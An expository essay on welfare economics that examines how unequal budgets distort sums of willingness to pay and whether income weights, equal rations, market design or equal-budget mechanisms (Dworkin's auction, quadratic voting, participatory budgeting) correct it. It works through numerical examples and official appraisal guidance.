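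Suppose Rosa and Edward each have utility equal to the logarithm of their spending, and Edward spends four times as much as Rosa. His marginal utility of money is a quarter of hers, so his Negishi weight is four times hers. A planner who used those weights to divide their combined spending would give him four fifths of it, the share he already has.

Negishi weights require no comparison of well-being between people. If we triple the numbers on Edward's utility scale, as in the table of clinic, park and racetrack, his marginal utility of money triples and his weight falls to a third, so the allocation stays the same. In *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2016) regard this as an advantage over equal weights on utilities, whose results change when someone rescales a utility function. They propose weights that match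 Negishi's in an ideal market and still work when taxes distort choices or people can't insure against every risk. In one of their examples, a government has to raise revenue and can do so without distorting anyone's behaviour. Under their weights, it taxes people in proportion to the market value of what they started with, whereas under equal weights it equalises everyone's wealth and consumption.

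The paper finds some support here for the view that market rewards are just. But Negishi's theorem holds for any initial distribution of ownership, and the weights come from the outcome they are supposed to justify. If Edward inherited half the town, his marginal utility of money would fall and his weight would rise.

The unweighted sum uses these same weights. Nyborg calculates that counting every dollar equally means weighting each person's well-being by 1/(∂*Uᵢ*/∂*aᵢ*), which is 1/*μᵢ*. Schlee and Khan prove a related result about money-metric utility, which measures how well off someone is by the smallest amount of wealth that would let her live as well at given prices. Every competitive equilibrium maximises the sum of these amounts at its own prices, whether one person owns everything or everybody starts with equal shares. The economist Paul Samuelson, who made the measure popular in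 1974, had warned that it would be an "illogical perversion" to think that maximising the sum was ethically warranted.

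## How far do unequal budgets distort the sum, and can weights correct it?

Suppose a surgeon earns $200,000 a year and a cleaner earns $20,000. A new road would shorten the surgeon's drive to work, a benefit he values at $1,000. It would also bring traffic past the cleaner's window, and she would need $400 to make up for the noise. In dollars, the road produces a net gain of $600.

Suppose that each person's well-being is the logarithm of their income, so that a 1% rise in income does everyone the same amount of good. The surgeon's gain is worth 0.5% of his income, and the cleaner's loss is worth 2% of hers. His well-being rises by about 0.005 and hers falls by about 0.02, so the road lowers total well-being. A dollar does ten times as much good for the cleaner as for the surgeon, so the road would raise the total only if her loss were below $100.

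The sum of dollars has the wrong sign here because the ratio of the two people's marginal utilities of money (10) is larger than the ratio of their valuations (2.5). If the cleaner earned $100,000, a dollar would do only twice as much for her as for the surgeon, and the sum would have the right sign. Unequal budgets are therefore most likely to give the sum the wrong sign when the gains and losses are close in size and fall on people with very different incomes.

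### Prices and equal rations

Unequal budgets also matter when nobody calculates a total, because in a market a scarce good goes to whoever will pay the most for it. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compares a market with a scheme that gives everyone the same ration. He has in mind goods such as medical care, legal aid and basic food, which a society may want to distribute by need whatever its view of the income distribution. He acknowledges that singling out goods in this way departs from standard welfare economics, which leaves people to decide how much of one good to trade for another.

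Each person in his model has a need *ε*, which is how much more or less of the good she needs than the average person, and a marginal utility of money *λ*, which is higher for the poor. Weitzman scales these so that *ε* averages zero and *λ* averages one, and he assumes that needs are unrelated to income. At a price *p*, each person buys

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. The price is multiplied by *λ* because paying $10 costs a poor person more well-being than it costs a rich one. Someone has a greater need, in this model, if she buys more than other people with the same income.

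The supply is fixed at *x̄* per person. Ideally each person would get *x̄* + *ε*, which is what she would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman measures the loss from any other allocation by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal.

With equal rations, everyone gets *x̄*. Each person's gap is then *ε*, and the loss is *V*[*ε*], the variance of needs. In a market, the price settles at the level *p̂* where average demand equals supply, so *A* − *Bp̂* = *x̄*. Substituting this into the demand equation shows that each person gets

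*x̄* + *ε* − *Bp̂*(*λ* − 1)

The market responds fully to differences in need, but it also moves some of the good from people with a high *λ* to people with a low one. The loss is *B*²*p̂*²*V*[*λ*]. Prices therefore do better than rations when

*δ* = *V*[*ε*] − *B*²*p̂*²*V*[*λ*]

is positive, and rations do better when it is negative.

For example, suppose a town has enough carers to give each resident ten hours of home care a week. Half the residents are rich, with a *λ* of 0.5, and half are poor, with a *λ* of 1.5. Within each group, half need one hour more than average and half need one hour less. Let *Bp̂* be 4.

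| | Ideal hours | Equal ration | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, greater need | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Rich, lesser need | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Poor, greater need | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Poor, lesser need | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The market gives rich people with lesser needs two hours more than poor people with greater needs. Equal rations ignore need, but they cause a smaller loss because needs are so similar. If needs instead varied by three hours in either direction, the loss from rations would rise to 9 while the loss from the market stayed at 4, so the market would do better. If everyone had the same *λ*, the market would produce the ideal allocation exactly.

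Nobody can observe *λ*, so Weitzman rewrites the criterion in terms of purchases. The total variance of purchases at the market price is *σ*² = *V*[*ε*] + *B*²*p̂*²*V*[*λ*], so *δ* = 2*V*[*ε*] − *σ*². An economist can estimate *V*[*ε*] from differences in purchases among people with the same income. Prices do better when *V*[*ε*] is more than half of *σ*². In the table it is only a fifth. The test is less reliable when needs and income are related. If the poor have greater needs but the rich still buy more, the test makes the market look better than it is.

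Weitzman's measure also leaves out the money people pay for the good. He warns that who receives this money "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", since it could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. Sah (1987) includes this money in *Queues, Rations, and Market*. He assumes that the poor own no shares in the firms that sell the good, and that they buy less of it than average even at a low official price. Under these assumptions, the poor do best with rations they can resell, then rations they can't resell, then queues, and worst in a free market. The rich do best in a free market, provided they own a larger share of the good than they consume.

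Suppose the government sells each person up to ten units at $2, and the resale price is $5. A poor household that would have bought only four units without resale can now buy all ten, keep four, and sell the other six for $18 more than they cost. Weitzman assumed that allowing resale makes everyone better off. Sah shows that it can hurt people who want more than an equal share, because without resale the poor leave part of their rations unbought, and the government can set a higher limit for everyone else.

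### Designing a market around unequal budgets

Equal rations are a crude way to deal with unequal incomes, and a government that controls a market has other options. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, study a market in which each buyer and seller privately knows how much she values the good and how much she values money. The designer wants to maximise total utility but must balance the budget and can't force anyone to trade.

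A trader's behaviour depends only on the ratio of her value for the good to her value for money. A seller who would accept as little as $5 may not care much about the good, or she may badly need the money, and the designer can't tell which. But if the designer knows how these values are distributed across the population, she can calculate the average value of money among such sellers. *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* proves that maximising total utility is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of money gains, in which each trader's weight is the average value of money among traders with the same ratio. A low asking price can therefore be evidence that the seller's dollars should count for more.

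The 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets* includes an example with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. Each seller has one unit of the good, and the value of a unit is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Buyers gain *v* − *p* from a purchase, and sellers gain *mp* − *v* from a sale, where money is worth *m* times as much to sellers as to buyers. The market clears at a price of 1/(1 + *m*), which is 0.5 if *m* is 1 but only 0.2 if *m* is 4. The sellers' poverty lowers the price they get because they compete with one another for sales.

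With *m* at 4, the designer's options compare as follows. The totals follow from the formulas in the draft.

| | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Share who trade | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-clearing price | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Price floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.66 |
| Separate prices, surplus shared among sellers | 0.50 | 0.125, plus 0.1875 whether or not they sell | 50% | 1.00 |

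If the designer has to set one price for everyone, the market-clearing price is best until *m* reaches 3. Above that, she should set a higher price and choose by lottery which sellers get to trade. If she can charge buyers more than she pays sellers and share out the difference, she can improve on the market whenever *m* is above 1. The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that a ride-hailing company could use the gap between what riders pay and what drivers earn to buy insurance for all its drivers. If enough people signed up as drivers just for the insurance, this would fail and a price floor would be better.

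Sellers may also differ in how much they need money. Suppose 100 people are willing to sell for $10, and their lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between $0 and $10. At a price of $10, they gain $500 in total. If the designer raises the price to $12 but still buys only 100 units, 120 people will want to sell, and she must choose among them at random. The chosen sellers gain an average of $6 each, or $600 in total. She has spent $200 more to make sellers $100 better off, because some units now come from people who were less willing to sell. This is worthwhile only if the sellers who benefit value money more than twice as much as the people who would otherwise have received it.

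The 2018 draft concluded that a designer should never ration buyers, because the poorest buyers tend not to buy, so a lower price doesn't help them. The published supplement no longer treats this as a general rule and applies similar reasoning about the factor of two to both buyers and sellers.

These results assume that the designer can't change the distribution of income. Economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1976 that if people differ only in how much they can earn, and their choices among goods don't depend on how much they work, the government needs only an income tax to maximise welfare. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) uses this theorem as its benchmark to examine whether market intervention can still be justified when the government also sets the income tax.

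### Evidence from valuation surveys

The road and the home-care market are invented examples, so they don't show how much the treatment of money matters in actual valuations. Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, reanalysed seven studies that asked people what they would pay to protect or improve environmental goods, such as the Norfolk Broads, a wetland in the east of England. Several studies used more than one version of their questions, which gave 18 groups of respondents.

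The standard approach assumes that a dollar adds the same amount to everyone's well-being. If all households share the cost of a project equally, the most it should cost each of them is then the average bid. Medin and colleagues compared this with the opposite assumption, that everyone gets the same benefit from the environmental good and bids differ only because money matters more to some people than to others. A person's marginal utility of money is then proportional to 1 divided by her bid, and the highest acceptable cost is

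1 / (average of 1/bid)

Under the alternative assumption, the highest acceptable cost can't exceed the ordinary average, so the standard approach always makes the project look at least as good as the alternative does. In one of the paper's illustrations, nine people bid $10 and one bids 5 cents. The ordinary average is about $9, but the highest acceptable cost under the alternative assumption is only about 48 cents, because the low bid implies that the tenth person values money 200 times as much as the others.

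In the 18 groups, changing the assumption reduced the highest acceptable cost by a factor of between about 2 and 307. These calculations exclude everyone who offered nothing or refused on principle to pay. When the researchers included these people and treated each as bidding 5% of the lowest positive bid, the factors ranged from 23 to 22,434. In one of the groups that valued the Broads, which had about 1,800 respondents with zero bids excluded, removing the single lowest bid cut the factor from 11 to 5.9.

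One project would have cost an estimated $43 to $65 per household. The average bid was more than $100, and under the alternative assumption households would still have accepted a cost of $85 to $97, so the project passed either way. But if the researchers kept the zero bids and treated them as very small positive bids, the acceptable cost fell to $1.30 and the project failed.

These results don't show that income distorts the standard sum by a factor of 300. Bids in one group ranged from half a penny to £1,000, far more than differences in income could plausibly explain. People also differ in how much they care about wetlands, and some low bids may be mistakes or protests. The alternative assumption ignores these other causes, while the standard one ignores differences in what money is worth to people. Medin and colleagues recommend neither, but they point out that economists had adopted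 the standard assumption for convenience, without evidence, and that it can decide the result.

### The dispute over deaths in poor countries

The largest differences in budgets are between countries. They became a political issue in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was completing its second assessment. A chapter led by the economist David Pearce reviewed estimates of the damage from warming, including deaths.

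Economists usually value deaths by asking what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $150 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. People in poor countries can't pay as much, and some of the research behind the chapter valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor one at a tenth of that or less.

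Critics, including officials from developing countries, objected that this treated the lives of the poor as worth less. They also pointed out that rich countries had produced most of the emissions. In the summary that governments approved, the IPCC acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add those values across countries.

The lower values are legitimate when a poor country is deciding how to spend its own money. If it had to spend $1.5 million per death prevented, it would have less for food and clinics, which its people might want more. But this doesn't justify using the lower values to measure the damage one country's emissions do to another, because the people at risk aren't choosing how to spend their own budget. In 1997 Pearce and two other economists, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, proposed keeping the values people themselves express and multiplying them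 by welfare weights before adding them across countries.

### Weights based on income

Such weights usually take the form

*wᵢ* = (*Y*₀ / *Yᵢ*)^*e*

where *Yᵢ* is the person's income and *Y*₀ is a reference income, often the median. The exponent *e* is the percentage by which the marginal utility of money falls when income rises by 1%. If *e* is 0, every dollar counts the same. If *e* is 1, well-being is the logarithm of income, as in the road example. The formula keeps only the part of the welfare weight that reflects the marginal utility of money, so it gives no further priority to people who are worse off.

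With a reference income of $40,000, the weights change the result for the road as follows.

| *e* | Surgeon's weight | Cleaner's weight | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 400 | +600 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 800 | −600 |
| 1.4 | 0.105 | 2.64 | 105 | 1,056 | −951 |

A different reference income would change the size of the totals but not their sign. The cleaner's weight is always 10^*e* times the surgeon's, so the road fails whenever 10^*e* is above 2.5, which happens when *e* is above about 0.4.

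Weights with an *e* of 1 would also have counted every death equally, as the IPCC's critics wanted, if willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death is proportional to income. Someone with a tenth of the income then has a tenth of the valuation but ten times the weight. With an *e* of 1.4, a death in the poorer country would count about 2.5 times as much as one in the richer. But if every death is an equal loss and *e* is 1.4, willingness to pay should rise faster than income, so an analyst who gets this unequal result should doubt one of the assumptions.

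One of several ways to estimate *e* is to look at people's choices about risk. Suppose someone has an even chance of doubling her lifetime income or losing part of it. If *e* is 1, she would accept a possible loss of up to half her income, but if *e* is 2, no more than a third. Her choice indicates how quickly the value of extra money falls for her as her income rises, but using it to compare her with someone else requires assuming that both have the same utility function.

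Another method starts from income taxes and assumes that legislators want everyone to give up the same amount of well-being. In that case

*e* = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on her last dollar, this gives an *e* of about 1.6. The estimate is reliable only if the assumption about legislators' aims is right, but legislators also care about revenue, incentives and votes.

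Economists can also estimate *e* from how reported life satisfaction changes with income. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell did this in 2008 with surveys from more than 50 countries and got about 1.26. This method comes closer to measuring well-being than the others, but the estimate may be wrong if people use the satisfaction scale differently, for example if a cleaner and a surgeon mean different things by 7 out of 10.

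The methods tend to give values between 1 and 2. That is a wide range when incomes are very unequal, because the cleaner's dollars would count 10 times as much as the surgeon's at a value of 1 and 100 times as much at 2. But the road fails at every value in the range, so the uncertainty doesn't matter here.

### Official practice in 2026

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending, set *e* at 1.3 for analysts who used weights. HM Treasury replaced it in February 2026. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that some of the changes respond to concerns that earlier guidance had favoured London and the South East. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages analysts to examine who gains and loses from a project, and to use weights where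 relevant.

The basic calculation in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still counts pounds equally. In pounds, a transfer costs the payer as much as it benefits the recipient, so the guidance treats it as making society neither better nor worse off in itself. Analysts can leave transfers out of the main total but must include them in a separate analysis of which groups gain and lose.

The guidance does allow for diminishing marginal utility when comparing people living at different times. It discounts most costs and benefits over the first 30 years by 3.5% a year, partly because people will probably be richer in future and an extra pound will do less for them. Health benefits have a lower rate of 1.5%, because a year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. An *e* of 1 and income growth of 2% a year would produce this gap of two percentage points. So an unweighted appraisal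 adjusts the value of a pound for expected income growth over time, but not for differences in income between people today.

The Department for Transport has developed its own method for using weights. In May 2026 it published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a review of the method by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies. The review also considers how benefits can pass from one market to another. For example, if a faster bus service raises rents along its route, landlords may gain more than passengers, and weights based on passengers' incomes would then overstate how much the service helps the poor.

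In November 2023, the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the US guidance for federal regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with an *e* of 1.4. Agencies that did so also had to report the unweighted figures. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke this revision and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe effects on different groups separately.

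### Objections to income weights

Critics of weights, including Harberger, say weights justify very wasteful projects. If *e* is 1, a project that costs the surgeon $1,000 is worth doing if it gives the cleaner more than $100. If *e* is 1.4, $40 is enough. A cash transfer would waste much less, but it is an alternative only if the government is willing to make it.

Hendren's weights, which reflect the cost of such transfers, are much smaller. Dworczak and colleagues cite his conclusion that gains to the poor should count up to twice as much as gains to the rich. If the cleaner's dollars count twice as much as the surgeon's, the road passes again, because the weighted total is 1,000 − 2 × 400 = +200. The government could build the road, tax the surgeon $800, lose half of that in the transfer, and still give the cleaner $400 to cover her loss. The surgeon would end up $200 ahead and the cleaner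 no worse off. This reasoning justifies the road only if the government actually compensates her.

Another objection is that weighting makes a value judgement look like a measurement. Reporting *e* as 1.4 can suggest that someone has measured how much more a dollar is worth to the poor. Setting *e* to 0 is also a value judgement, but an analyst can instead report the value of *e* at which the decision changes, about 0.4 for the road. A reader who thinks a dollar is worth at least 2.5 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income can then reject the road without choosing an exact value of *e*.

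Weights can also correct for income twice. Governments often use one national value for an hour of travel time or a reduced risk of death, whatever the incomes of the people affected. If an analyst also applies income weights to these benefits, an hour saved counts ten times as much for the cleaner as for the surgeon when *e* is 1, even if both would benefit equally. The weights are designed for valuations that people express with their own money. They should still be applied to any money people pay towards the project, because those payments come out of unequal budgets.

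To weight people's valuations by income, an analyst needs to know their incomes, but usually has only averages for groups or neighbourhoods. A retired couple with a large house and a small pension may get the same weight as a family that can't pay its rent. *Redistributive allocation mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2024) studies how to allocate goods when a designer can see only a public label for each person and has to infer the rest from what people will pay. Better records would reduce these errors, but two people with the same income can still differ in savings, debts and the number of people they support, which all affect what a dollar is worth to them.

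## Does giving everyone the same budget solve the problem?

Income weights correct for unequal budgets after people have expressed their valuations, and analysts rarely know enough about each household to set the weights well. An institution that controls the goods it hands out can instead invent a currency and give everyone the same amount. Unlike the equal rations that Weitzman compared with a market, equal budgets let people with different wants get different goods.

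The philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of equality on this idea in 1981. He imagined castaways who want to divide the resources of a desert island fairly. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which have no use except as money, and they bid for everything on the island. The auctioneer splits any lot that someone wants only part of, and adjusts prices until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again.

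### Why nobody envies anyone else's bundle

Dworkin counts a division as equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Economists call such a division envy-free, though the term doesn't refer to the emotion. The *Editors' Note* to a 1985 review of Dworkin's theory credits the idea to Duncan Foley and Hal Varian. Foley introduced it in 1967. In 1974, Varian defined a fair division as one that is both envy-free and efficient. A division is efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

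The auction passes the test because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices. If Bob's bundle costs 100 clamshells, Ann could have bought it with her own 100. She bought something else, so she likes her bundle at least as much as his. If Ann had started with 300 clamshells, Bob could not have afforded her bundle and might well prefer it. Dworkin accepted this, remarking that the auction would have no appeal if the castaways had "struggled ashore with different amounts of money in their pockets" (quoted in Williams and Otsuka, *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*).

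Suppose Ann and Bob are the only castaways, and the island has an orchard and a fishing ground. Ann values the orchard at 9 and the fishing ground at 6, while Bob values them at 2 and 4. Half of either resource is worth half as much. If Ann and Bob each have 100 clamshells, the market clears when each resource costs 100. Ann buys the orchard and Bob buys the fishing ground, because those give them the most value per clamshell. Neither would swap, so the allocation is envy-free. Splitting both resources equally would also be envy-free, but Ann would get 7.5 instead of 9, and Bob 3 instead of 4.

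Other divisions are also efficient and free of envy. If Ann got the orchard and a quarter of the fishing ground, the division would still be efficient, and Bob would value her share and his own equally, at 3. So in a small group, the two requirements don't single out the result of an equal-budget auction. They are more restrictive in large groups. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond 2004) describes results showing that in economies so large that no individual can influence prices, strong forms of efficiency and absence of envy together characterise the outcomes of competitive markets.

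The argument for the auction requires only that Ann and Bob can each rank the bundles, which even Robbins would have allowed. Because it involves no comparison between Ann's well-being and Bob's, it can't show whether the auction produces the largest total well-being.

### What an equal-budget market maximises

Economists call the result of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of prices and a division of the goods such that everyone gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford with the common budget, and demand equals supply. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that when utility is linear, as it is for Ann and Bob, this equilibrium maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms.

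In the example, the equilibrium gives a product of 9 × 4 = 36, and no other division gives a higher one. Giving Ann everything would produce the largest sum, 15, compared with 13 in the equilibrium. The next table shows what happens if we multiply Bob's values by 4 or 5 and leave Ann's unchanged.

| Bob's values | Equal budgets | Total | Division with the largest sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
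| 2 and 4 | Ann orchard, Bob fishing ground | 13 | Ann gets both | 15 |
| 8 and 16 | Ann orchard, Bob fishing ground | 25 | Ann orchard, Bob fishing ground | 25 |
| 10 and 20 | Ann orchard, Bob fishing ground | 29 | Bob gets both | 30 |

The equilibrium is the same in every row because Bob always gets twice as much from the fishing ground as from the orchard, and his purchases depend only on that ratio. But which division has the largest sum depends on how much he has at stake compared with Ann. The equal-budget division happens to have the largest sum in the middle row, but neither person's purchases distinguish that row from the others.

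We can derive the Eisenberg-Gale result by comparing a planner's choices with a buyer's. Let *vᵢⱼ* be the value of one unit of resource *j* to person *i*, and *uᵢ* her total utility. A little more of the resource raises log *uᵢ* at the rate *vᵢⱼ*/*uᵢ*. A planner who maximises the sum of logarithms therefore gives each resource to the people for whom this rate is highest. Now multiply the highest rate by the common budget *B* and call the result the price *pⱼ*. For everyone who gets some of resource *j*,

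*vᵢⱼ*/*pⱼ* = *uᵢ*/*B*

and for resources that person *i* does not get, *vᵢⱼ*/*pⱼ* is no higher than *uᵢ*/*B*. Everyone therefore gets only the resources that give them the most utility per clamshell, which are the ones they would have bought. The cost of person *i*'s bundle is the sum of *B* × *vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ*/*uᵢ* over the amounts *xᵢⱼ* in it, and this equals *B*, because the terms *vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ* add up to *uᵢ*. For Ann and Bob, the formula gives a price of 100 × 9/9 = 100 for the orchard and 100 × 4/4 = 100 for the fishing ground.

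Multiplying Bob's values by 4 adds the constant log 4 to the sum of logarithms, so the best division stays the same. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) pairs this property with a second one. Two people with Bob's tastes and 50 clamshells each would together get what he gets with 100. A person's influence on the outcome therefore depends on how many clamshells they have, and a group gains nothing by splitting its budget among more people.

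Like other competitive equilibria, this one maximises the Negishi-weighted sum of utilities. Here each person's weight is proportional to 1/*uᵢ*, so a person who gets more total utility from the island has a lower weight per unit of utility. Bob's weight is 9/4 times Ann's.

The result holds for linear utility, and Eisenberg extended it in 1961 to concave utility functions in which doubling a bundle doubles its utility. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) studies other utility functions. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a cake. Ann's utility equals the fraction she eats, and Bob's is the square root of his fraction, because he gets full sooner. With equal budgets, they buy half each. The product of their utilities is highest when Ann gets two thirds, but Bob would then prefer her share. So maximising Nash welfare can leave envy, which an equal-budget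 equilibrium prevents. Garg and colleagues prove that the gap is limited. With concave utility functions and equal budgets, everyone in the division with the highest Nash welfare values their own bundle at least half as much as they value anyone else's. Every equilibrium also reaches at least 69% of the highest possible Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean of people's utilities.

### Equal influence and equal worth

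Giving everyone the same budget does not make a unit of the currency worth the same to everyone, which an unweighted sum requires. In the first row of the table, Ann and Bob have equal budgets, but one clamshell adds 0.09 units to Ann's utility and only 0.04 to Bob's, less than half as much. Equal money led to equal weights earlier only because everyone also had the same utility function and the same health, surroundings and so on. Equal budgets do give people equal influence, in the sense that no one can outbid another person because they started with more.

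Dworkin would not have regarded this as a fault. He rejected the view that a fair society should make everyone equally satisfied, because such a society would have to give more to people with expensive tastes. If Bob needed champagne to be as content as Ann is with water, he could claim part of her share. In the auction, he pays for champagne what other people would have paid for it, and has fewer clamshells left for everything else. A person's share is measured by what others would have bid for the things in it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) points out that this makes the market part of the definition of an equal share, although people usually think of markets as a source of inequality.

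In *On the currency of egalitarian justice*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) objects that people don't choose all their tastes, so Dworkin's position conflicts with its own aim of protecting people from bad luck. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which is expensive. If Paul can't help what he enjoys, his expensive taste is bad luck in much the same way as an illness.

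The two philosophers disagree about what people owe one another, but neither view implies that the auction measures total well-being. An institution that gives everyone the same budget can reasonably claim to have treated them as equals. To claim that the result also does the most good, it would have to show that people have about the same amount at stake.

### Quadratic voting with credits and with money

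The same distinction matters when people use equal budgets to vote. Suppose the town holds two referendums, one on closing the main street for a Saturday market and one on opening the pharmacy at night. On a scale that makes their gains comparable, Edward would gain 10 from the market and doesn't care about the pharmacy. Rosa would gain 40 from the pharmacy but lose 30 from the market, because it would stop the bus she takes to her diabetes appointments. The market would lower their total well-being by 20.

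In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, say 100, and *x* votes on one issue cost *x*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten use up the whole budget. The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes across issues. If every vote cost one credit, a voter would spend all her credits on the issue where a vote did her the most good.

Suppose each extra vote has the same small effect *q* on the chance of getting one's way, whatever the issue and however many votes one has already cast. A voter with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on then chooses her votes to maximise *q*(*u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂ + …), subject to *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … = 100. When she has *x* votes on an issue, another one costs about 2*x* credits, so each extra credit spent there gains her *qu*/2*x*. At the best split, this is the same for all the issues she votes on, or she would move credits from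 one to another. Her votes are therefore proportional to her utilities:

*xₖ* = 10*uₖ* / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

We can draw each person's utilities as an arrow, with one dimension for each issue. Giving everyone equal credits rescales each arrow to a length of 10 without changing its direction. Edward's utilities of (10, 0) become votes of (10, 0). Rosa's utilities of (−30, 40) have a length of 50, so they become votes of (−6, 8). The market passes by 10 votes to 6, although Rosa loses three times as much from it as Edward gains.

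Rosa loses because she has more at stake in the ballot as a whole. The pharmacy matters to her, so she spends credits on it that she would otherwise use to oppose the market, and without the pharmacy question the market vote would be tied. The votes add up to a reliable measure of the total only if everyone's utilities have about the same length. That is more plausible for a long ballot on varied subjects than for two referendums about transport and medicine. But even a long ballot underweights a group that has more at stake in most of the questions, as people with chronic illnesses often do.

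Equal lengths also depend on the assumption about *q*. If Rosa expects a close result on the market and an easy win on the pharmacy, she should move some votes from the pharmacy to the market. Her votes would then reflect her guesses about how other people will vote as well as her own stakes.

The best-known version of quadratic voting, by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, uses real money. Voters pay *x*² dollars for *x* votes, and the organisers return the money to the electorate. A voter who would pay *v* dollars to get her way buys votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth to her, so 2*x* = *qv*, where *q* is the chance that one more vote changes the result. Because *q* is the same for everybody, votes are proportional to willingness to pay, and the side with the larger total willingness to pay wins. Lalley and Weyl proved that in a large electorate, under their assumptions, this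 system captures almost all the gains that would come from deciding by a correct sum of willingness to pay.

Paying in money thus preserves differences in how much people have at stake, but it also brings back unequal incomes.

| | Edward | Rosa | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from the market | +10 | −30 | Rejected |
| Votes with 100 credits each | +10 | −6 | Approved |
| Willingness to pay if a dollar is worth the same to both | +$10 | −$30 | Rejected |
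| Willingness to pay if a dollar is worth five times as much to Rosa | +$10 | −$6 | Approved |

Credits and money can both count Rosa's losses at a fifth of what they should, credits because she also cares about the pharmacy and money because she is poor. A designer choosing between the two should ask whether people differ more in income or in total stakes.

### Food banks, courses and city budgets

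Feeding America, the national network of food banks in the United States, distributes donated food through a market of this kind. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, even if that food bank already had plenty of the same food. It then gave its members a currency called shares and let them bid for truckloads. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, estimated that the change raised the value of the food to the food banks by about a fifth.

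The food banks that serve more poor people get more shares, so budgets differ between food banks but are closer to equal per person in need. The designers could do this because they knew roughly how many people each food bank served and could treat that as a measure of its stake. A town that hands out voting credits has no comparable record of how much each resident has at stake.

The Wharton business school assigns course places with a method devised by the economist Eric Budish. Students report how much they value different courses, and a computer looks for prices at which every student can get the best schedule their budget will buy. Course places can't be divided, which causes a problem that Ann and Bob did not have. If two students with the same budget both want the last place, both will demand it at any price they can afford, and neither will at any higher price. Budish's method therefore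 makes the budgets slightly unequal and accepts small mismatches between supply and demand. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists for indivisible goods is computationally hard even with two buyers who have equal budgets.

Wharton introduced the system in 2013 to replace an auction in which students bid points. Budish and his colleagues reported that satisfaction and perceived fairness rose substantially in student surveys. This is good evidence that equal budgets can work for a complicated allocation in which everyone wants the same kind of thing. It is weaker evidence about total benefit, because a student who needs a particular course to start a career gets the same budget as a student who is curious about it.

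Cities have used equal budgets to choose public projects. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, and most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead divides the money equally among the voters on paper, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 residents are voting on how to spend $100,000. Sixty want two $50,000 playgrounds, and the other forty want a $40,000 library. Under the usual method, the playgrounds get all the money. With equal shares, the sixty have $60,000 between them, enough for one playground, and the forty have $40,000, enough for the library.

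*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) compared the two methods in an experiment with more than 1,800 people recruited online. Participants voted on projects in an imaginary city, with descriptions and costs from real elections. Each used one of six voting formats, such as approving a few projects, ranking them all, or dividing 100 points among them. The two methods produced similar total welfare, but equal shares gave more stable results. It funded almost the same projects whatever the format, and its results rarely changed when the researchers counted only a quarter to a half of the votes.

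The finding about welfare is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could not observe what the projects were worth to people and had to estimate it from the votes. For people who divided 100 points, they used the points as the estimate, so every voter was assigned the same total stake. An experiment of this kind can't detect whether equal budgets give too little weight to people with more at stake. It did show that expressing strength of preference is difficult. People who divided points were the least able to recall simple facts about their own vote afterwards, and they felt that the points captured their preferences less well than approving a few projects did.

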